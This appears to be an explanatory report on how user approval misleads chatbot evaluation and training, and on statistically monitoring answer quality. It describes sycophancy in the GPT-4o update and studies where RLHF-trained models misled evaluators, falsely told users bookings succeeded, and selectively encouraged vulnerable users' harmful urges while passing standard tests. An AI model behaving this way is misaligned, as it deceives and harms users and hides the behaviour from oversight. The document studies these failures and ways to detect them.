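The objective version got the lowest satisfaction score, 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. But participants didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one, even though the strongly sycophantic version gave up nearly all its right answers under pressure. With about 50 people per version, the study could have been too small to detect a difference of about a quarter of a point. The ordinary model already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time in other tests, so there may have been little approval left to gain. If so, disagreement would lower satisfaction, but extra flattery would barely raise it, and part of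 the gap Cheng and colleagues found would come from people penalizing criticism.

Naveed and Fain didn't show that people prefer wrong answers to right ones. Their policy questions had no right answers, and they measured accuracy under pressure in a separate test that no participant saw. They also couldn't separate the effect of what the objective version said from the effect of how it said it, and participants found that version less respectful. Cheng and colleagues' first experiment varied tone and agreement independently. Taking the participant's side raised quality ratings, while a warmer tone made no significant difference. Disagreeing more warmly may therefore not keep users happy, although a friendly style is not the same as a tactful way of telling someone they are wrong.

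### Do people want the truth?

Better information should lower people's approval of wrong answers if they approve because they believe them, but it won't help much if they simply enjoy them. For factual questions, belief seems to matter more, since Warren and colleagues' participants turned sharply against wrong replies once they learned the truth.

The evidence on personal advice is more mixed. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", and according to the earlier version of the paper, they mentioned objectivity about as often as those who used the critical one. That suggests they mistook flattery for an impartial opinion. But in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people could choose between a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic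 one. At least some of them seem to have wanted company more than a second opinion, because they more often praised their choice for understanding them and for being easy to talk to. People who picked the challenging AI more often praised its advice as objective.

Ratings of real conversations fit both explanations. *Who's in Charge?* examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that they might leave users with false beliefs, moral judgements that were not their own, or actions at odds with their values. The risk of false beliefs is the clearest danger to accuracy. It most often came from Claude agreeing with what the user already thought, and outright invention was rare. Severe cases of this kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and Anthropic says that Claude's influence in these personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

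In a sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds. The researchers also looked at the few cases where the transcript suggested that the harm had already happened:

- Where users had taken up a false belief, approval was still above average. Most users in such cases went on believing.
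- Where users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message it had written, approval was well below average. Some wrote that they regretted it instantly.

The second group's low approval is partly built in, because expressions of regret were among the signs that the software used to identify that group. This makes it weaker evidence that approval falls once people see the consequences, as it did after Warren and colleagues' reveal. The high approval among people with false beliefs is more informative, since they didn't have to be pleased to be counted in that group. Even so, the study can't show how the same people would have rated a more sober reply. The ratings also don't reflect the later views of users who discovered the damage after the conversation and never came back.

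### What helps people judge better, and its effect on satisfaction

One remedy is for the chatbot to sound only as sure as it is. To estimate the effect, Steyvers and colleagues went back to their second experiment and kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model had given a low probability. They measured two things. One was how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. The other was calibration error, which groups answers by how confident people were in them and compares that confidence with the results:

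calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share that were right|

Suppose a user thinks each of 20 answers has a 90% chance of being right, but only 12 (60%) are. The user gives each of another 20 answers a 50% chance, and 9 (45%) are right. Each group has half the answers, so the calibration error is ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.175. Adding "I am not sure" to every answer might reduce this error, but it wouldn't help anyone tell which answers are wrong.

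Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved both measures, but not participants' own answers to the exam questions. Even when they doubted the model, they mostly could not do better. Across the exam experiments, they went along with its answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, on questions where the model scored 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mainly helps people who can look it up or ask an expert.

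Admitting doubt also lowers approval somewhat. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, a sign of low confidence lowered perceived accuracy by 0.15 points, whether the reply was right or wrong. After the reveal, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a sign of high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen a sign of low confidence. The first group probably started with more trust, so the second group's smaller fall doesn't prove that admitting doubt builds trust in the long run. But an operator who collects ratings only at the end of the chat will record the drop in approval that a warning causes and miss any benefit that appears later.

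Stating a chatbot's confidence as a percentage may not make it clearer. Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred "85%" to "high confidence", but they disagreed about what the percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the reply was right, and others as the share of the reply that was accurate. One interviewee thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

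Checking sources helps more directly, if people do it. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which people who verified the sources became better at deciding when to rely on an answer, though they still trusted some wrong ones. Other trials found that people often ignore links, but engage more with evidence that opens inside the chat. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed similarly wanted the relevant excerpt next to the claim, so they wouldn't have to search a whole page for it.

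Marking doubtful passages has had mixed results. In one trial that Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. In another, highlighting text according to how factual it was made answers easier to check and increased users' trust compared with plain text. So helping people find errors doesn't always make them less satisfied. The effect seems to depend on whether the marking saves them work or only makes them doubt the answer.

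## What happens when user approval guides training and releases?

When a company trains a chatbot to win users' approval, or releases whichever version wins the most, approval becomes a less reliable sign of a good answer. The process favours anything that earns a thumbs-up, including flattery. OpenAI had this problem with a ChatGPT update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

### Reading a metric and optimising it

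An operator can use approval ratings only to monitor a chatbot, or it can optimise for approval by using the ratings to change what the chatbot says. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model learned from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, its score is a prediction of approval. An operator also optimises for approval when it runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions, and launches the one they like more.

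Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. This can happen with user approval even when users tend to prefer correct answers. Suppose, for example, that users reveal a mistaken belief in their questions, and the chatbot writes three kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Users who would approve |
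|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 60% |
| Wrong and unconvincing | 25% | 30% |
| Wrong, but agrees with the user and flatters them | 5% | 90% |

Wrong answers get 40% approval on average, compared with 60% for correct ones. An answer's approval rate has a 0.60 correlation with its correctness, so someone who sees only the ratings could reasonably treat approval as a sign of accuracy.

Now suppose the chatbot drafts *N* answers to each question and sends the one with the highest expected approval. It sends a flattering answer if at least one draft is flattering, which has probability 1 − 0.95ᴺ. It sends a correct answer if no draft is flattering and at least one is correct, which has probability 0.95ᴺ − 0.25ᴺ.

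| Drafts per question | Approval | Correct | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 70% | 5% |
| 2 | 61% | 84% | 10% |
| 4 | 65% | 81% | 19% |
| 16 | 77% | 44% | 56% |
| 64 | 89% | 4% | 96% |

Choosing the draft with the highest predicted approval from a small set improves both approval and accuracy, because it mostly removes unconvincing wrong answers. As the number of drafts grows, approval keeps rising but accuracy collapses. A better reward model wouldn't help, because this one already predicts approval perfectly.

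Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the same effect in training. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(*β* × reward)

where *β* is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If the reward is the approval rate, flattering answers in the example start out 14 times rarer than correct ones. Their odds against correct answers double each time *β* rises by about 2.3 (ln 2 / 0.3), and the two become equally common when *β* reaches about 8.8.

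Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models favour agreement. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing replies got a higher average reward than the corrections. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest.

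These reward models mostly learned from people choosing between answers to a prompt. Thumbs ratings may be worse, because the person who holds the mistaken belief also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes a reward favor sycophantic answers more, but they didn't test it.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model's April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and one of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT.

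Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the experts who test each model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its launch evaluations tracked it. The company had only the testers' unease as grounds for holding back the update, and launched it because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

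The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday the fault was clear. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

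OpenAI knew what it had added to the training and which tests it had run, but it was less certain of the cause. In what it called an early assessment, it said it believed that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

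A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had said more definitely that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model became overly supportive "as a result". OpenAI could have tested that explanation by retraining the model without the thumbs signal, but neither statement reports such an experiment. The episode is therefore strong evidence that good approval figures can lead a company to launch a bad version, but weaker evidence that training on approval made the version bad.

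User feedback at first helped to hide the fault but later helped to reveal it, and OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". OpenAI doesn't explain why feedback had both effects, but part of the reason may be that its A/B tests used aggregate measures, such as the share of thumbs up and how much people used the model. A change that mildly pleases most people and alarms a few can raise all of these measures. Once everyone has the new version, many more people are alarmed, even if they are still a small share of users, and they can describe what is wrong.

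### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta has published figures from a live experiment of the kind OpenAI didn't report. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart, which they do about 0.1% of the time. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave this prediction alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

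| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The model therefore learned to end conversations by saying goodbye. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user whose messages were unclear. Both heart-trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

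An operator who looked only at the hearts would have picked the third version. But the helpfulness score fell, so two measures of a good answer moved in opposite directions once the training targeted one of them. This doesn't show that the answers became less accurate, because the helpfulness score comes from another reward model, which learned from trained annotators' preferences.

Thumbs-up ratings have similar quirks. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so a model trained on these ratings would learn not to ask clarifying questions. Users also gave a thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where flattery is common.

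A higher reward-model score doesn't always lead to higher engagement, as version 12 of the model shows. A reward model trained on user conversations rated its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9% in live use. A second reward model, trained on conversations with Meta's own staff and contractors, had rated the new answers higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two win rates, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning. They no longer consider thumbs ratings suitable as a direct training target and use predicted ratings only to help rank candidate answers for the training data. Their ultimate goal was engagement, so even their successful versions weren't necessarily more accurate.

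### Did training teach models to mislead people?

Two experiments from 2024 tested for behavior worse than flattery. Both used small models that are now long out of date, and one has since drawn serious criticism.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human judgements. The models answered questions about long stories or wrote short programs. People had three minutes to judge a story answer or ten to judge a program. Their approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the models were trained, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

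| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories | Votes on Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | The two easiest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models' fabricated evidence was more convincing, and their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests people wrote.

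*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) traced much of this to the setup. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story, so it couldn't penalize wrong answers. The model had no way to find the right answer and could only learn to sound persuasive.

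The critics repeated one of the three setups with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing information therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the newer model or the reasoning step also mattered. The critics didn't repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model.

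A version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that companies with less computing power often have to shorten their training texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check a long source.

The second argument is somewhat persuasive for user ratings, since users often can't check an answer either. But a chatbot that retrieves documents can read its sources, while Wen's model usually couldn't see the relevant part of the story. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor its judge has the facts than of how often ordinary training misleads people.

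In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give lower ratings when the chatbot reported the error honestly, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

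In another setting, users talked about harmful urges, such as returning to drugs, and only 2% would reward the model for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise those users from what it knew about them and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, since the test questions contained none of the cues that set off the behaviour.

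The team also used an automated judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped falsely reporting successful bookings and instead nudged people not to travel. Adding general safety data barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

Williams and colleagues decided what their simulated users would reward, so the study can't show how many real users give such feedback. The later cases at OpenAI and Meta show milder versions of chasing approval in real products, but they don't confirm that models target vulnerable people. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which also trained models on simulated audiences, found that small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk too. Carroll, a lead researcher on the Williams study, disputes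 only whether Wen's experiment is good evidence of that risk.

### Measuring sycophancy itself

The most direct remedy is to measure sycophancy itself, since user approval hides it. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main on a fixed set of prompts resembling real conversations. OpenAI also checked a random sample of answers from early A/B tests on live traffic. Sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users.

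OpenAI called the live figures preliminary, and they don't show how common sycophancy still was. The baseline was the most recent GPT-4o, and OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months before, so undoing that mistake doesn't fully explain the improvement.

OpenAI trained on a sycophancy score, so Goodhart's law applies to that score as well. A model could learn to avoid flattery that the grader recognises and keep subtler kinds. To find out whether this had happened, people could label a random sample of live answers without seeing the automated scores.

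OpenAI also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when those concerns rest on testers' judgement and the A/B tests look good. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. The testers' unease about the April update turned out to be justified, which supports the change. But one case can't show how often such unease would hold back a good model.

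A third remedy is to run A/B tests for longer and measure later outcomes. After the rollback, OpenAI said it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it reported no results. In Meta's data, new users who marked a 10-percentage-point higher share of answers with a heart on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them, so hearts could predict continued use without predicting long-term value. For a chatbot that helps with benefit claims, whether the office accepted the claim would be a better measure than whether the user returned.

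Developers can also change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example with three kinds of answer, taking 0.4 off the score of each flattering answer would put it below the correct ones, and the highest-scoring of 16 drafts would then almost always be correct. But applying the penalty requires detecting that the user's belief is false, which again requires ground truth, and a model under training may start producing flattering answers that the detector misses.

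### Why keep approval as a signal?

User approval provides information that other measures lack. Annotators follow a company's guidelines, which may not reflect what users need, and an accurate answer can be too long or too technical to use. OpenAI still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Approval is also a more useful measure when nobody is optimising for it. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot that weren't trained directly on users' heart reactions, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the predicted and actual rates of hearts. They recommend using the predicted rate to screen new versions, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the prediction mainly reflects a positive tone.

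Giving user approval a small weight in the training reward may still be worthwhile. In the example, choosing between two drafts raised accuracy from 70% to 84%. Meta's middle version gained hearts without the repeated goodbyes, although its helpfulness score fell slightly and the gain in hearts could have been anywhere from about 1% to 19%. No general rule gives the right weight, so a developer has to try several and watch a measure that the training doesn't target.

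A cautious operator could let poor user approval block a release without letting good approval outweigh other concerns. Under that rule, the favourable A/B tests in April 2025 would not have been enough to justify launching the update, and OpenAI would first have had to find out what was bothering its testers.

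## Can monitoring show that answer quality has fallen?

Monitoring can show that a score has fallen, though detecting a modest fall takes thousands of labelled answers. A lower score alone doesn't show that the chatbot got worse, because users may have started asking harder questions or the judge may have changed. To find the cause, an operator has to keep some of these factors (chatbot, questions and judge) fixed while the others vary.

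### What can move a live score

| What changed | Example | Did the answers get worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider substitutes a compressed version that is cheaper to run | Possibly |
| Prompt | The operator tells the chatbot to keep answers short | Possibly |
| Documents | A benefit rate rises in April and nobody updates the page | Yes, though groundedness stays the same |
| Serving software | Some requests go to wrongly configured servers | Yes, for those requests |
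| Judge | A new version is stricter | No |
| Users or their questions | A tax deadline brings harder questions | Not on any given question |

An operator that rents a model may not know when the provider changes it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a model) for over four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first tokens and looked for sudden shifts in the averages. They found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. No provider confirmed any of them, though one said it made changes regularly.

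Checking GPT-4.1 this way costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for asking it 100 algebra questions every hour. The check can detect a single step of extra training, but it doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse. It also needs the probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints on one large marketplace returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text.

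Changing the provider can matter even if the model's name stays the same. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) found large differences in stability between providers offering the same model.

### Harder questions, same chatbot

Suppose a council's chatbot wrongly answers 3% of everyday questions, such as those about library hours, and 18% of questions about benefits. In April, the benefit rules change, so people ask about benefits more often.

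| Topic | Share of questions, March | Share of questions, April | Wrong answers, March | Wrong answers, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 80% | 67% | 3% | 3% |
| Benefits | 20% | 33% | 18% | 18% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 6% | 8% |

The overall error rate rises by a third, although the chatbot is as good as before on each topic. Even if the chatbot had improved, with error rates falling to 2.5% and 17%, the April average would still have been 7.3%.

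To remove the effect of the mix, the operator can apply April's error rates to March's questions:

adjusted error rate = Σ (topic's share in March × topic's error rate in April)

Here that is 0.80 × 3% + 0.20 × 18%, or 6%, so nothing has changed. The adjustment works only for the topics the operator has defined. If people ask harder questions about benefits than they used to, the error rate for benefits will rise and the chatbot will seem to have got worse.

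A change in the mix of questions can also hide a real decline. If people who get bad answers about benefits stop asking, the remaining questions are easier and the average improves.

### How many answers it takes

To compare two periods, an operator needs roughly this many labelled answers from each:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). For a rise from 6% to 8%, *n* is about 2,550, if every label is right.

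The judge in the earlier example of 100,000 answers (sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.95) would flag 8.9% of answers before the rise and 10.2% after it. Because the true 2-point rise appears as only 1.3 points, and false alarms add noise, the operator needs about 8,000 answers per period to detect it.

| Rise in error rate | Answers per period, perfect labels | Answers per period, this judge |
|---|---|---|
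| 6% to 12% | 350 | 1,000 |
| 6% to 8% | 2,550 | 8,000 |
| 6% to 7% | 9,500 | 31,000 |

Judging 8,000 answers automatically may well be cheaper than having people label 2,550. But the calculation holds only if the judge stays equally accurate. A one-point drop in its specificity would add about 0.9 points to the share of answers flagged, which is most of the 1.3-point gap.

The formula also assumes that answers are independent. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that this is rarely true in deployment, because each message depends on the ones before it. If an operator labels four answers from each conversation, and errors within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the operator needs 1.9 times as many labels (1 + 3 × 0.3) as independent answers would require. Labelling only one answer per conversation avoids this problem.

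Finding no errors in 300 answers is still compatible with an error rate near 1%, because at a 1% rate the chance of that result is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, after *n* answers without an error, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free answers. Running the same 300 test questions every day for a month doesn't count as 9,000 answers, because repeating them adds no information about questions outside the set.

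### Control charts and repeated looks

A control chart, a tool that factories have used since the 1920s, shows whether a week's result is unusual. The operator plots each week's error rate and draws limits three standard deviations above and below the normal level. With 500 labelled answers a week and a normal error rate of 6%, the limits are

6% ± 3 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 500), or 2.8% and 9.2%

The chart would give a false alarm at the upper limit only about once every six years, but it is slow to detect modest changes. If the error rate rose to 8% and stayed there, the chart would take five or six weeks on average to signal it.

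A cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, is faster because it adds up small excesses. For a suspected rise from 6% to 8%, the operator uses the midpoint, 7%, as the reference:

new total = max(0, old total + this week's error rate − 7%)

Suppose the alarm goes off when the total passes 3 points, and the error rates over three weeks are 8.2%, 7.6% and 8.9%. The total goes from 1.2 to 1.8 to 3.7, so the alarm goes off in the third week, although no week's error rate reached 9.2%. On average, this chart would detect the rise in about four weeks, with fewer false alarms than the first chart. A lower threshold would detect it sooner but raise more false alarms, a trade-off Xie describes as central to this kind of monitoring.

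Dashboards make daily checks easy, but each check adds a chance of a false alarm. An operator that tests each day's data at the 5% level against a well-established normal rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month (1 − 0.95³⁰). Repeatedly checking a single growing sample raises the risk less, because the checks share data, but ten evenly spaced checks still raise it from 5% to about 19%. Xie recommends anytime-valid methods, which use wider margins so that the false-alarm rate holds however often the operator checks.

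### Six faults at Anthropic

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of periods when its Claude models gave worse answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers three infrastructure bugs from August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers three changes to products built on the models, chiefly the programming assistant Claude Code.

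| Fault | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same person |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers |
| Bug in a compiler | 25 August 2025 | 4 September, for the first model | 10 | A prompt that worked once and then failed |
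| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Earlier reasoning deleted at every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Worse code |

The first bug affected only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it reached 16%. Suppose misrouting made a further 20% of the affected answers wrong, starting from an overall error rate of 6%. When the bug affected 0.8% of requests, the overall error rate would have risen by 0.16 percentage points, and detecting that would have taken about 350,000 labelled answers per period. At 16%, about 1,100 would have been enough.

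Users were better placed to notice the fault because, once one message was misrouted, their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.

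Anthropic's benchmarks and safety tests hadn't shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Afterwards, Anthropic developed more sensitive tests, added a check for unexpected characters, began running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, and worked on better tools for investigating complaints.

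Some of these faults may have needed ordinary software testing more than monitoring. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time.

Many of the same difficulties returned in 2026. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March. At first it could hardly distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Fortune (2026) reported that by the time Anthropic published its explanation, several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

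The three changes got past the tests in different ways. For the first, the tests had shown that less reasoning made Claude slightly less capable and much faster. Anthropic accepted that trade-off but reversed it after users objected, so it had misjudged what users wanted.

The second change contained a bug that appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour. It passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Finding the cause took over a week.

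The third change, an instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 at the end, passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised to roll out changes gradually if they might make the model less capable, and said more of its staff would use the same version as the public. A check on the rented model, like the one Chauvin and colleagues ran, would have missed all the 2026 faults, because they were in the products and didn't change the underlying service.

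### Complaints without one large cause

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that public complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, increased in the autumn of 2025 while the main product metrics showed no immediate sign of a problem. OpenAI's team spent a week testing possible explanations and found no single fault that would account for a steady decline.

The team did find smaller problems. Tests on each type of hardware showed that some older machines performed slightly worse, and the team removed them. A bug that made answers switch language in mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The team also tested every version of the command-line program since 0.40 and every prompt change from the previous two months, and found none that explained a decline.

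Part of the change was in how people used Codex. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a summary, and this happened in a growing share of sessions. Tests confirmed that Codex performed worse the more often it did this in a session. Average quality could therefore have fallen with no change to the model, as it did for the council's chatbot when more people asked about benefits.

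### Was GPT-4 getting worse in 2023?

A dispute over GPT-4 shows how a change in behaviour can look like a loss of ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. Some headlines said ChatGPT was getting stupider.

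A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that the first version of the study had asked only about primes. The reply also reports a test on 500 composite numbers (numbers that are not prime), in which the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". A program that always answers "prime" scores 100% on a test of only primes and 0% on a test of only composites, even though it cannot tell them apart.

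Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites and still measured a fall from 84% to 51%. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. The reply excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew composites at random, and most of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could often recognise these easy cases.

Most of the fall occurred because the June version of GPT-4 usually just answered yes or no, although the prompt told it to think step by step. The March version had followed that instruction. When the prompt left it out, the March version scored 60% and the June version 51%.

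The programming result depended even more on how it was scored. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, the share of programs that passed rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The June version did fail for any operator whose software ran the raw output, but removing the marks would have fixed the problem. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

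### Which check isolates which fault

| Check | What it keeps the same | Fault it can isolate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test questions, run daily | Questions and right answers | A change in the chatbot: model, prompt, documents or servers | Faults outside the test set, or on a small share of requests |
| Frozen judge and human-labelled answers | The judge and a set of answers | A change in the judge | A judge that does worse on new kinds of question |
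| Replaying old questions on a new version | The questions | The effect of the new version | How users would have responded to the new answers |
| Randomised holdback | The period and the mix of users | The effect of the new version in live use | Faults that both versions share |
| Breakdown by topic and language | The kind of question | A change in the mix, or a fault in one group | Questions that get harder within a group |

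Fixed test questions work best when they take the same route as users' questions, because otherwise they won't reach a misconfigured server. An operator can run them twice a day, once with the normal search and once with passages saved earlier. If only the score from the normal search falls, the fault is probably in the documents or the search. Someone also has to update the correct answers when the rules change.

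**Freezing the judge** means keeping the same model and prompt. When the provider withdraws the model, the operator can run a replacement judge on answers that people have already labelled. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends setting aside a fixed set of labelled answers before monitoring starts, so that any shift in their scores must come from the judge.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses such a set to decide how to handle a replacement judge. If the new judge's scores are all higher or lower by a similar amount, the operator can adjust them. If the new judge ranks the answers differently, the operator has to rescore the old answers with it. If its scores no longer separate good answers from bad ones, the operator should not use them.

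An unchanged judge can do worse because the conversations have changed, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift. Evaluators can detect this only with new human labels on recent conversations, not with the old labelled answers.

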